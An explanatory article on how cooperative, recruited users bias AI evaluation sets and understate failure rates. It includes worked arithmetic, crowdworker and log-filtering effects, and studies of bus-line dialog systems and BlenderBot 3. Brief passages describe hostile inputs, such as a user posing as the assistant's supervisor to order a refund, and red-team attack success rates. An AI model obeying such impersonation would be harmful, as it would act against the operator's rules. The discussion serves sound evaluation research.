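# Selection bias from cooperative users in AI evaluation datasets

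## Which users an evaluation set stands for

An evaluation set is a collection of inputs used to test an AI system. For a chatbot, the inputs are messages or whole conversations. Testers run the system on each input, grade the responses and publish the share that passed or failed. They often get the inputs from recruited users, who may be volunteers, paid crowdworkers, colleagues or existing customers. Recruited users tend to write clearly, follow the instructions and stay patient when an answer is muddled. Real users, who use the finished system for their own purposes, are more varied. Some are in a hurry, and a few want to find out what they can make the system do.

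If a system does worse with uncooperative users than with cooperative ones, a test written by cooperative users gives a failure rate that is too low. This is selection bias, the error that arises when some inputs are more likely than others to enter a sample and that likelihood is related to how well the system handles them.

### The population behind a score

A pass rate of 98% on 1,000 messages describes only those 1,000 messages. Most people want to know how the system will do on future messages, so they treat the 1,000 as a sample from a larger population, whether or not they have said which one.

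NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's work on the statistics of AI testing, calls the two readings benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it has a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The wider margin accounts only for random variation in which questions were drawn. It assumes that the questions in the set resemble those outside it, and no calculation on the set alone can show that the people who wrote its questions were all unusually polite.

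The assumption is often doubtful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The builders of 12.3% of them used only readily available datasets, which survey researchers call convenience sampling, and the builders of another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

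The target distribution is the mix of inputs that a system will receive in a particular use, and it is what a test ought to describe. For a rail company that plans to put a booking assistant in its app, it is everything passengers will type to the assistant, in the proportions they will type it, including what commuters type hurriedly on a crowded platform. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of target distribution as part of the claim that a test supports, and compares it with automated driving. Engineers evaluate a car for particular roads, weather and traffic, and need further evidence to claim anything about other conditions. If the rail company moves its assistant from the app to a station kiosk, the target distribution changes, and the old score may no longer apply.

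A clearly stated distribution can still be the wrong one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what a person types next can depend on the interface, the task and the model's last reply, so past conversations alone cannot establish what future ones will look like. Testers need a reason to think their inputs resemble future ones. For example, a new version of the assistant that misunderstands people more often will probably receive more angry follow-ups, which no fixed set of messages would contain.

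### Hostile, bizarre and careless inputs

Recruited users rarely supply three kinds of input that a rail assistant would certainly receive. In a hostile input, the user tries to abuse the system or make it misbehave. For example, a passenger whose refund claim has failed might insult the assistant, then pose as its supervisor and order it to pay. A bizarre input is far from anything the designers expected, but the user means no harm. For example, someone might paste in a recipe for lentil soup and ask which carriage it should travel in. A careless input is hasty, misspelt, incomplete, ambiguous or self-contradictory, such as "trian to york tmrw no leeds, back sun or mon".

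These kinds of users overlap, since an angry person can also make typing errors. Each kind may be a small part of the traffic. Statisticians call the rare inputs in a distribution its tail.

Survey researchers faced a similar problem when they moved their questionnaires online. *Selection bias in web surveys* (2010) names two causes: groups with less internet access are under-represented, and respondents often select themselves. Likewise, a call for people to help test a chatbot misses everyone who never sees it, and those who answer have already shown some willingness to help.

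### What the missing inputs do to the failure rate

The size of the error depends on how common the missing inputs are and on how badly the system handles them. Suppose that every input belongs to exactly one type. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

overall failure rate = sum over types of (share of inputs of that type × failure rate on that type)

Suppose a system fails on 1% of ordinary inputs, 10% of careless ones and 30% of hostile ones. Bizarre inputs are left out to keep the arithmetic simple. Real traffic is 90% ordinary, 7% careless and 3% hostile, but the recruited users write almost entirely ordinary inputs.

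| Type | Failure rate | Share in real use | Failures per 100 real inputs | Share in recruited set | Failures per 100 recruited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 90% | 0.90 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Careless | 10% | 7% | 0.70 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| Hostile | 30% | 3% | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| All | | 100% | **2.50** | 100% | **1.11** |

The true failure rate is 2.5% and the test gives 1.11%, so the test misses more than half of the failures. The gap comes only from the different shares of each input type, because the testers graded correctly and the system behaves identically in both settings on any given type of input. Hostile inputs are 3% of the traffic but cause as many failures as the ordinary inputs that make up 90%, so a test with almost none of them gives a much lower failure rate.

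A test that understates the failure rate can also rank two versions of a system in the wrong order. If a new version halves the failure rate on every type of input, the recruited set shows a halving. But suppose the new version halves failures on ordinary inputs, to 0.5%, and doubles them on hostile ones, to 60%. The measured rate drops from 1.11% to about 0.65%, while the true rate rises from 2.5% to 2.95%.

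### Why a larger set keeps the same bias

The same reasoning works without dividing inputs into types. Give each input in the target distribution its own chance of selection, *s*, and its own failure rate, *p*. On average, the set counts each input in proportion to *s*, so the rate that the testers can expect to measure is the mean of *s × p* divided by the mean of *s*. Subtracting the true rate, which is the mean of *p*, leaves

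bias = covariance of *s* and *p* ÷ mean of *s*

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the worked example, an ordinary input is about 33 times as likely as a hostile one to enter the set, and it leads to failure far less often. The covariance is therefore negative, and the formula gives the gap in the table, −1.39 percentage points.

Unequal selection does no harm when the covariance is zero. If all the volunteers in a test have surnames from the first half of the alphabet, the sample is unrepresentative, but this doesn't matter because a booking assistant presumably fails as often for Adams as for Young. Whether selection does harm can depend on which failure is being measured. Polite volunteers may give a good estimate of how often the assistant gets a departure time wrong, but a useless estimate of how often it answers an insult with an insult. Meng (2018),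 in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, makes the general point that data quality always depends on the particular study.

The formula does not include the number of inputs. In the example, 1,000 recruited inputs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and 100,000 inputs from the same kind of people narrow it to about 1.05% to 1.17%. Both intervals miss the true 2.5%, even though the second looks much more authoritative.

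Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out how expensive this can be. For any sample from a finite population, the error of the sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the spread of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the sample. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US election that ρ was only about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* equals 99, and the mean squared error is 99 × 0.005² × σ², or roughly σ² ÷ 400, the same as for a true random sample of 400 people. If the recruited set in the worked example amounted to one in every thousand real inputs, a correlation of about −0.003 would produce its whole error.

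Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with chatbot data. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which participants had rated every response, so the true average satisfaction was known. They then drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, and analysed them as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%. The skew here was towards unhappy users, the reverse of what recruitment produces, but the arithmetic is the same. Running an automatic grader over every conversation does not remove the bias if testers correct the grader's errors with the same skewed sample. Testers also cannot tell from the graded responses alone how skewed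 the sample was, so Kawano and colleagues recommend drawing samples with known probabilities from the start.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended a very large COVID-19 survey against critics who had used Meng's formula. They objected that the formula applies only to estimating a single figure for a population and that it does not account for measurement error. Both objections also apply to AI testing. A biased evaluation set may still be useful for tracking change over time if the bias stays constant, and a careless grader can introduce errors that no sampling plan will prevent.

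### How often a system fails, and whether it can be made to fail

People who test AI systems ask two questions that call for different samples. The first is how often a failure happens in use. To estimate this prevalence, the share of real exchanges in which the failure occurs, testers need inputs that mirror the target distribution, or a sample that differs from it in known ways they can correct by weighting. The second is whether anyone can make the system fail, and in what ways. To find out, testers run a stress test on inputs they choose because they expect failures. In the covariance formula, this deliberately links selection to failure, with the opposite sign from the link that cooperative users produce.

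OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports two figures for harassment. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time on conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled poorly. For conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would contain a potential violation of its harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for a newer model.

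The two figures need not change in the same direction. On the difficult harassment cases, the failure rate fell from 21.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to 17.8% for GPT-5.5. The estimate for representative traffic rose from the 0.047% implied by OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) to 0.056%. This rise may well be noise, because OpenAI based the two estimates on traffic from different periods and used a method that it calls experimental.

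Converting between a stress-test failure rate and the prevalence of failures in real traffic requires information that neither figure contains. A stress test of the invented system, using only hostile inputs, would give a failure rate of 30%. Calculating from this that hostile users cause 0.9 failures per 100 real inputs requires knowing that they send 3% of the traffic and that the testers' attacks resemble theirs. Nor can the failure rate on hostile inputs be calculated from prevalence alone, since a prevalence of 2.5% is equally consistent with a system that fails on 30% of hostile inputs and one that fails on 2.5% of inputs of every kind.

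Stress-test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a given number of attempts. A model that gives way once in 100 independent attempts would fail such a test 63% of the time if the test allowed 100 attempts, and 1% of the time if it allowed one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, estimates something definite only once the testers have specified which attacks they have in mind, in what proportions and under what conditions. A stress test therefore also represents a population of attacks.

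For the same reason, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model. Kaur also calculates what testers can conclude from a test with no failures. One reproducible harmful output proves that the system is capable of it. Clean results can't prove that the system is incapable of harm, however many there are, but they can put a limit on how common failures are. If a system fails 1% of the time, 299 independent inputs will produce at least one failure with a probability of just over 95%. That 1% applies only to the population the inputs came from. A set of 299 inputs from the recruited users in the table would contain 0.3 hostile ones on average, and about three in four such sets would contain none.

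## How recruitment, instructions and cleaning filter out difficult inputs

A message has to pass several steps to reach an evaluation set. The testers must reach the person who would write it, and that person must agree to take part. The instructions and the situation must lead the person to write that message rather than a tidier one. The testers must then accept the work and keep the message when they clean the data. The chance of selection, *s* in the earlier formula, is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the message passed the steps before it.

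Small preferences compound across steps. If an ordinary input is twice as likely as a hostile one to pass each of five steps, it is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to reach the finished set, close to the ratio of 33 in the rail example. This can happen without anyone excluding hostile users on purpose. If a step removes every input of some kind, later weighting cannot restore them.

### Volunteers

People who test a rail assistant without pay usually like the technology or want to help the company. Psychological research partly supports the idea that volunteers are helpful people. *The role of individual differences and attitude in willingness to participate*, an article on recruitment for brain-stimulation studies, cites Lönnqvist and colleagues, who found that agreeable and conscientious people are more likely to volunteer for research. It also cites Sedlar and Grezo, who found no link between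 personality and willingness to join health research. *Who Signs Up for Singlehood and Romantic Relationship Studies?* notes that couples who take part in relationship studies together report greater well-being than people in relationships who take part alone, and are more likely to still be together years later.

Other findings point the opposite way. Rosenthal and Rosnow suggested in 1975 that research volunteers seek approval more than other people do, but are also more unconventional and keener on excitement. *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* lists later work in which volunteers for early drug trials were more extraverted and less inhibited than the general population.

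Who volunteers for a study also depends on the invitation. Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, advertised a paid study in Poland in three versions. One invited people to talk about ordinary life events, one about a recent crisis such as a bereavement, and one about a recent crisis that had left them in low spirits. The volunteers answered 119 questions about symptoms of personality disorders. They reported an average of 26 symptoms in the ordinary-events version, 31 in the crisis version and 40 in the version that mentioned low spirits. A comparison group of 100 people who had never applied for a paid psychological study reported an average of 20.

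These volunteers did not have unusually few symptoms. The result applies only loosely to AI testing, because the questionnaire measured symptoms rather than how people write to a chatbot, and because the comparison group had also agreed to take part once the researchers approached them. The effect of the advertisement applies more readily. "Help us improve our assistant" and "Try to break our assistant" will probably attract different people, so a company that publishes only the first advertisement has already narrowed its dataset.

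### What the instructions ask for, and what the author has at stake

Someone who has agreed to help will usually write what the instructions request. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) criticised researchers for testing language user interfaces with invented tasks, scripts and people who would never need the product. One of their examples is VQA, a set of more than 750,000 questions about photographs. This research was partly inspired by the aim of helping blind people, who might photograph their surroundings and ask what is there. But sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions, and their instructions were to "stump this smart robot". They did write difficult questions, but a question designed to defeat a robot is difficult in a different way from one that somebody needs answered.

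Instructions can also give users the words to type. If a tester asks recruited users to "request a refund for a delayed return journey", many will probably type roughly that, whereas a real passenger might type "ur train made me miss my nans birthday". The instruction uses the company's own wording, which its assistant is likely to handle well.

Recruited users also have less at stake than real customers. Someone asked to imagine being refused a refund loses nothing when the assistant refuses it again, so they have little reason to come back six times, threaten legal action or pose as a supervisor. They also aren't typing in a hurry. Even an irritable volunteer may therefore seem patient in a test.

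### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers write for pay through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Testers can reject poor work, often without paying for it, and can restrict a task to workers with a high approval rating (the share of a worker's past submissions that testers accepted). Many testers also add attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers that identify people who are not reading.

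These controls are sensible, since some workers would otherwise submit random text. They also make it risky to write like a real passenger. A worker who submits "trian to york tmrw no leeds" may have it rejected, losing the fee and lowering the rating they need to get future work. A complete, polite and correctly spelt request is much safer. Testers can reverse the incentive by paying crowds to attack a system, but this produces a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary use.

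Crowdworkers can be careless too, but their carelessness produces easy questions. A crowdworker hurrying to finish the task may write "What time is the next train to London?" ten times, changing only the city. A hurried passenger wants something specific, but may leave out what they already know, change plan halfway through the message and make typing errors because they are using a phone with one hand. Their message therefore tests whether the assistant can work out what somebody means.

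Many crowdworkers now use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing model-written ones. This does not measure how common the practice is, because researchers can miss model-written answers or mistake human answers for them. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used models for open-ended questions.

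Model-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and a more positive tone than human writing, and authors who use a model sound more alike. An evaluation set that contains such text will probably have fewer typos, half-finished thoughts and angry messages. Suppose 7% of a set's inputs would be careless if people wrote them all. If 34% of the authors used a model that never produced careless inputs, that share would fall to about 4.6%. It would fall further if the hastiest workers were the most likely to use a model.

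Removing suspected model text can worsen selection bias. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such text, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign of it. After finding suspect answers, 25 excluded them from the data, 17 rejected the submissions and 17 blocked the workers. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from model-assisted ones in this kind of data. A rule against fast work will remove some pasted text, but it will also remove requests that a person typed in eight seconds, as passengers often do.

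### Existing customers

Existing customers have real journeys to make, so they represent future users better than people who imagine a journey. But they don't include the customers who gave up. Suppose 1,000 passengers try an assistant and it fails 100 of them. Half of those 100 stop using it, and everyone else continues. If the company later invites its current users to a test, only 50 of those 950 people, or 5.3%, will have had a failure, compared with 10% of everyone who tried the assistant. If the way people write contributed to those failures, the test will also contain too little of that kind of writing.

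Bans filter out difficult inputs more directly. A company has good reason to ban abusive customers, but a panel of current customers then lacks many of the people most likely to send hostile inputs, though some may return under new accounts. The panel also lacks people who never signed up, and they matter most when a company is about to expand. For example, a rail company that plans to replace its ticket offices with an assistant will soon serve passengers who have avoided its app for years.

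Some testers choose their inputs using customer feedback, which limits them to exchanges that prompted a reaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback that users give within a conversation, such as praise, corrections or rephrased requests, in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Positive feedback was rare. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, partly because users praised the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. A tester who treated praise as a sign of success would therefore mark some successful attacks as good answers.

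A language model identified the feedback used in the toxicity comparison. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, the model found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The comparison may therefore partly reflect which kinds of feedback the model could recognise.

### Sets built from real conversations

Deployment logs avoid the artificial situation of recruited users because they record people using the system for their own purposes. But raw logs are awkward to use as tests because they contain private details, repeated messages and requests that nobody can grade. The people who turn logs into evaluation sets therefore filter them again, usually for good reasons.

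#### Choosing hard tasks to compare models

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, reduced more than a million conversations to 1,024 tasks. Their source was WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. They wanted varied tasks that were hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and applied these filters:

- They removed requests of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to control quality.
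- They removed conversations of more than five turns, which tend to wander between topics.
- They kept only English, and removed toxic conversations because they were testing ability and not content moderation.
- They dropped near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, for variety.
- They discarded tasks that three language models all rated as easy, and human reviewers removed nonsensical ones.

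These choices suit a comparison of models, but a WildBench score cannot measure how a chatbot responds to abuse or to a message that just says "refund???". It also cannot measure how often a chatbot fails its users overall. Dropping easy tasks makes the set harder than real use, and dropping toxic ones may make it easier, so a failure rate based on the set could be too high or too low. The five-turn limit also removes many conversations that went badly. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' messages late in long conversations, and most of it was negative.

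*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 tasks drawn from 200,000 requests to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A language model gave each request one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as complexity and asking for a specific output without ambiguity. Li and colleagues discarded every request with fewer than six points, so an ambiguous request could remain only if it had all the other qualities. They also dropped whole topics with low average scores, including groups of trivial messages such as "hi".

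They tested whether this helped by applying the same method to WildChat and comparing the filtered set with 250 WildChat requests chosen at random. Model rankings from the filtered set had a rank correlation of 0.915 with human voters' rankings, compared with 0.455 for the random requests. Simple requests do little to separate models, because most models answer them well. The random requests are still the better sample for estimating how often a model fails WildChat's users, because each request in the collection had the same chance of selection.

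#### Making agent tasks gradable

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, are harder to test from logs because the tester must recreate the user's files and programs. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 110,170 sessions of OpenClaw, a system that lets a language model edit files and run commands, and ended with 281 tasks, about one for every 390 sessions.

Some of the data that Lv and colleagues removed, such as automated messages and sessions in which the agent had no tools, was irrelevant to their purpose. Other steps directly affect how the dataset represents difficult users. They removed greetings and requests without a clear enough purpose, then sessions that had failed or were unclear and left no result that a program could check. They also merged repeated attempts at the same task, although people often repeat a request because the first attempt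 went wrong. Finally, they rewrote each request to stand alone, filling in references to earlier messages and details that the user had left implicit. Without this rewriting, an agent might fail only because it lacked information that the original agent had.

Lv and colleagues checked whether the finished set still resembled the log by comparing the types of task, the number of user turns, the number of tools available and the number of times the agent used them. All four differences were below 0.045 bits of Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. This is good evidence that the mix of tasks stayed similar, but none of the four comparisons measures how clearly people wrote. The filters could have removed every confusing request within every type of task and still produced the same results.

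The finished instructions are clear. Lv and colleagues found that 91.8% of the 281 include a constraint, such as a file format or a quantity, but they measured this after rewriting them. The best model solved 65.8% of the tasks. This figure covers only complete requests based on the work of employees of the organisation that ran the system. It doesn't measure how often an agent misreads an incomplete request, or how an agent responds to a stranger who wants to misuse it.

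*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this filtering by drawing 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, an agent for scientific work, and giving nine models each user's first message word for word, with any attached files. This left no correct answers to grade against, so three language models judged the responses.

Brueckner and colleagues dropped 22 of their 200 sessions because at least one model refused the request and they wanted to score every model on the same tasks. They acknowledge that the set therefore does not cover requests near the limits of what models will answer. Most of the judges considered Claude Opus 5 fully successful on 75% of the remaining 178 tasks. Its rate on all 200 could be anywhere from about 67%, if it had failed on every missing task, to 78%, if it had succeeded on every one. Brueckner and colleagues also discarded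 everything after the first message, so the test does not measure how a model responds to a user who is unhappy with its answer.

#### Dropping lengths, duplicates and awkward categories

Length limits can raise or lower a failure rate. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected model behaviour and its causes, using only WildChat transcripts of 400 to 8,000 characters. Very short requests tend to produce generic answers with little to explain, and long ones take more resources to investigate. In K-Bench, all nine models scored lower on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest quarter. The drop was 0.7 points out of ten for Claude Opus 5 and 3.4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A minimum length would therefore have made K-Bench harder, and a maximum length easier.

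Karvonen and colleagues also kept at most five requests with the same first 100 characters, because automated programs had filled WildChat with near-identical ones. This limit is reasonable for finding many different behaviours, but the remaining requests can't be used to estimate how often each one occurs. For example, if 500 passengers ask where their refund is and the assistant misleads them all, a set without duplicates contains only one of those failures.

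The exclusions in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) affect all three kinds of difficult input. Potts and Sudhof wanted to know how often a chatbot fails without any open sign of trouble from the user. They started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and removed those in which the chatbot refused immediately, since these contained no real exchange to analyse. They also removed conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, which were mainly attempts to make the chatbot break its rules, sexual requests and inputs too ambiguous to categorise. The remaining conversations are closer to ordinary use.

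Potts and Sudhof then drew 100,000 conversations at random and had a language model label them. The model found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Because they sampled after the exclusions, both figures describe only the conversations that remained. People who attack a chatbot may object more openly when it fails, and people with muddled questions may be less likely to notice a failure, so the 79% could be too high or too low for WildChat as a whole.

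### Finding out what each step removed

Counting the inputs lost at each step is a useful start, but a small loss can matter more than a large one. In the rail example, removing the 3% of inputs that are hostile removes 36% of the failures. Testers therefore also need to know how the system performs on the discarded inputs. If they keep rejected submissions and filtered conversations, they can run the system on a random sample of each. Losses that occur before anyone writes anything are harder to detect, and testers have to look for them by comparing groups of people or varying the conditions.

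| Step | Who or what is lost | How to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Customers who left, people the company banned, people who never signed up | Compare the invitation list with closed accounts and with the people the system will serve next |
| Getting agreement | People with no interest in helping | Record the response rate, and compare the inputs that differently worded invitations produce |
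| Giving instructions | Requests in the user's own words | Measure how much wording the inputs share with the instructions |
| Creating a situation | Haste, anger and persistence | Compare repeated requests, complaints and conversation length with a deployment log |
| Accepting and paying for work | Rough or fast writing, and human writing that model text has replaced | Keep rejected work, and test the system on a random sample of it |
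| Filtering a log | Short, long, toxic, repeated or unclear inputs | Count the losses from each filter, and test the system on a random sample of them |
| Rewriting requests | Missing details and ambiguity | Run the original and rewritten versions, and compare failure rates |
| Keeping only tasks that every model attempts | Requests that some models refuse | Calculate the highest and lowest results that the missing tasks allow |

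## What changed when real users replaced recruited ones

The most direct way to measure how recruitment affects a test is to give the same system to recruited and real users and compare how often it fails. The clearest such comparisons come from telephone systems that predate today's language models by more than a decade. Callers answered a short series of questions, and the systems often misrecognized the answers, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate a modern assistant's. The comparisons do show how much results can change when a system moves from the laboratory to real use.

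### Calls to a Pittsburgh bus line

Let's Go, an automated telephone service built at Carnegie Mellon University, gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. The local transport authority redirected callers to it at night, when no staff were available. It asked callers where they were leaving from, where they were going and when, then looked up a bus.

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) began *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* by surveying how researchers tested spoken dialog systems. The 15 studies they examined each had 10 to 72 participants. Most researchers recruited students or colleagues, and only one team used a market research company to find likely users. Nearly all set fixed tasks in a fixed order, and most worked in a quiet laboratory.

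Ai and colleagues then followed the usual method and recruited 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh, who called Let's Go from a laboratory landline to ask about three journeys. The researchers showed the journeys in maps and pictures so that callers would choose their own words. They compared the 102 usable calls with 200 calls the public made over four days.

Recruited callers in the laboratory completed 80.7% of their calls, while real callers completed 67%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few calls. Treating every call as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each recruited caller made up to three calls. A call counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to search and then announced a result, so some completed calls may have ended with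 the wrong bus.

The recruited callers seemed more patient. They stayed for more turns and used more words in each, while real callers interrupted, asked for help and switched to the keypad more often. Recruited callers also spoke faster. Ai and colleagues suggest this may be because they sat in a quiet room, while a real caller might be standing in the street, worried about missing a bus.

The calls had much the same structure in both groups. The system asked for information, callers supplied it, and the system confirmed it at similar rates in each group. A tester who compared only these patterns might have concluded that the laboratory was a good substitute for real use.

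Noise and silence, rather than uncooperative callers, could account for much of the gap in completion between real and laboratory calls. The caller's first turn contained only background noise in 20% of the real calls, compared with 2% of the laboratory ones. If all of those calls failed, the system completed about 84% of the other real calls and 82% of the other laboratory calls, which leaves no gap. This assumption is extreme, since a caller can recover from a bad start.

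The reason the laboratory figure was wrong hardly matters for estimating how often the service fails, since people did call from noisy places and the figure was wrong for them either way. It does matter for choosing a remedy. If the test's main fault is that it was run in a quiet room, recruiting ruder or hastier callers will not fix it.

The assigned journeys also differed from what real callers wanted. Many real callers already knew their bus and needed only the time, and most opened with a route number, while recruited callers often opened with a place. One of the three assigned journeys required a change of buses, which Let's Go was not designed to handle, so easier journeys might have widened the gap between recruited and real callers.

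Real users can also be less demanding than recruited ones. Ai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Turunen and colleagues, who found that requests to repeat something were much less common in real use than in usability tests.

### A ranking that reversed

In the 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge, which used the same Pittsburgh bus information line, a test with recruited callers overstated one system's performance much more than the others'.

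*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, compared systems from four teams. Speech researchers from those teams called each system first, following scenarios made up mostly of pictures. The organisers then connected three of the systems to calls from the public in July and August 2010. They left out System 2, a student's class project that had connection problems and a low completion rate.

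The table shows how the calls ended, as percentages. It leaves out calls in which a member of the public never took a turn.

| System and callers | Correct result | No information | Wrongly said it had no bus | Wrong bus details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, researchers | 64.9 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 26.3 |
| System 1, public | 60.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| System 3, researchers | **89.4** | 1.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
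| System 3, public | 64.6 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 3.5 |
| System 4, researchers | 74.6 | 9.6 | 0 | 15.7 |
| System 4, public | **71.9** | 11.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

System 3 came first with the researchers, but System 4 did with the public. Each lead is about 2.5 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, so the reversal is probably real. Only System 3 clearly did worse with the public. The other two systems fell by less than five points, and the researchers made fewer than 100 calls to each, so those falls could easily be due to chance.

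If the transport authority had chosen a system using the first test alone, it would have picked System 3 and expected 106 failures in every 1,000 calls. It would have got 354, compared with 281 from System 4. Knowing that laboratory tests tend to overstate performance would not have changed the choice, because System 3 would still have come first if the authority had subtracted 14 points, the gap that Ai and colleagues found, from every score.

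The researchers' calls were also a poor guide to what needed fixing. Most failures in those calls were wrong bus details, but when the public called, this was the least common kind of failure for all three systems. The systems more often gave no information or wrongly said that they had no suitable bus.

Speech recognition seems to explain much of System 3's fall. The word error rate is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, misses or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. It was about 28% for both System 3 and System 4 when researchers called. When the public called, it rose to 42.5% for System 3 but only 35.7% for System 4.

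System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the answers easier to recognise. System 3 directed callers less and confirmed their answers least often of the three systems, which made its calls the shortest. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers' way of speaking may have depended less than real users' did on how a system prompted them. If so, the researchers' skill hid the advantage of System 4's slower design.

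Several other differences could have affected the result:

- **Hang-ups.** The organisers counted every call that ended without information as a failure, although some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived. Dropping all such calls raises completion with the public to 75% for System 3 and 81% for System 4. System 4 still leads, so hang-ups alone do not explain the reversal.
- **Knowledge of the city.** Most of the researchers did not know Pittsburgh and asked only about the journeys in their scenarios. The public could ask about any route, including ones that the service did not cover. This makes the two groups' requests hard to compare, but all three systems faced the same public.
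- **Noise.** Street noise also reached all three systems. It could change their order only by harming one more than another, which is something that a buyer would want to know.
- **Telephone faults.** Black and colleagues suspect that some calls never reached System 3. If bad lines also distorted the calls that did get through, part of its fall had nothing to do with who was calling. This is the hardest objection to dismiss, because it may apply to one system only.

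### BlenderBot 3 and the public

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the public (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). A small advertising campaign attracted the first visitors, who had to be adults in the United States and accept the site's terms.

The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge the visitors' messages as well as the chatbot's. Three crowdworkers read each message, and the majority decided. They judged 31% of the visitors' messages to be bad. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate (about 13% of all visitors' messages), 35% were off topic or ignored the chatbot, and 21% were nonsensical or incorrect.

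Shuster and colleagues did not judge recruited users' messages in the same way, so these figures don't measure how much worse the public behaved. The figures also come from an experimental chatbot with no particular job, which attracts people who want to see what it will do. A chatbot with a specific task, such as a rail assistant, would probably receive fewer insults and more misspelt station names.

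A larger follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months to measure how well the chatbot responded to these visitors. It classed a conversation as adversarial if the site's automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages. Crowdworkers judged 22.8% of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations to be bad, compared with 14.5% in standard ones, and 2.4% to be inappropriate, compared with 0.59%.

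A tester who had seen only the standard conversations would have measured the rate of bad messages as 14.5% instead of 16.9%, an error that many testers could accept. The tester would also have measured the rate of inappropriate messages as 0.59% instead of 1.1%, underestimating it by almost half.

Xu and colleagues describe the 5% threshold as relatively arbitrary. The comparison may also be partly circular, because the filter checked the chatbot's messages as well as the visitors'. If flags on both counted, some conversations may have qualified as adversarial because of the chatbot's flagged messages.

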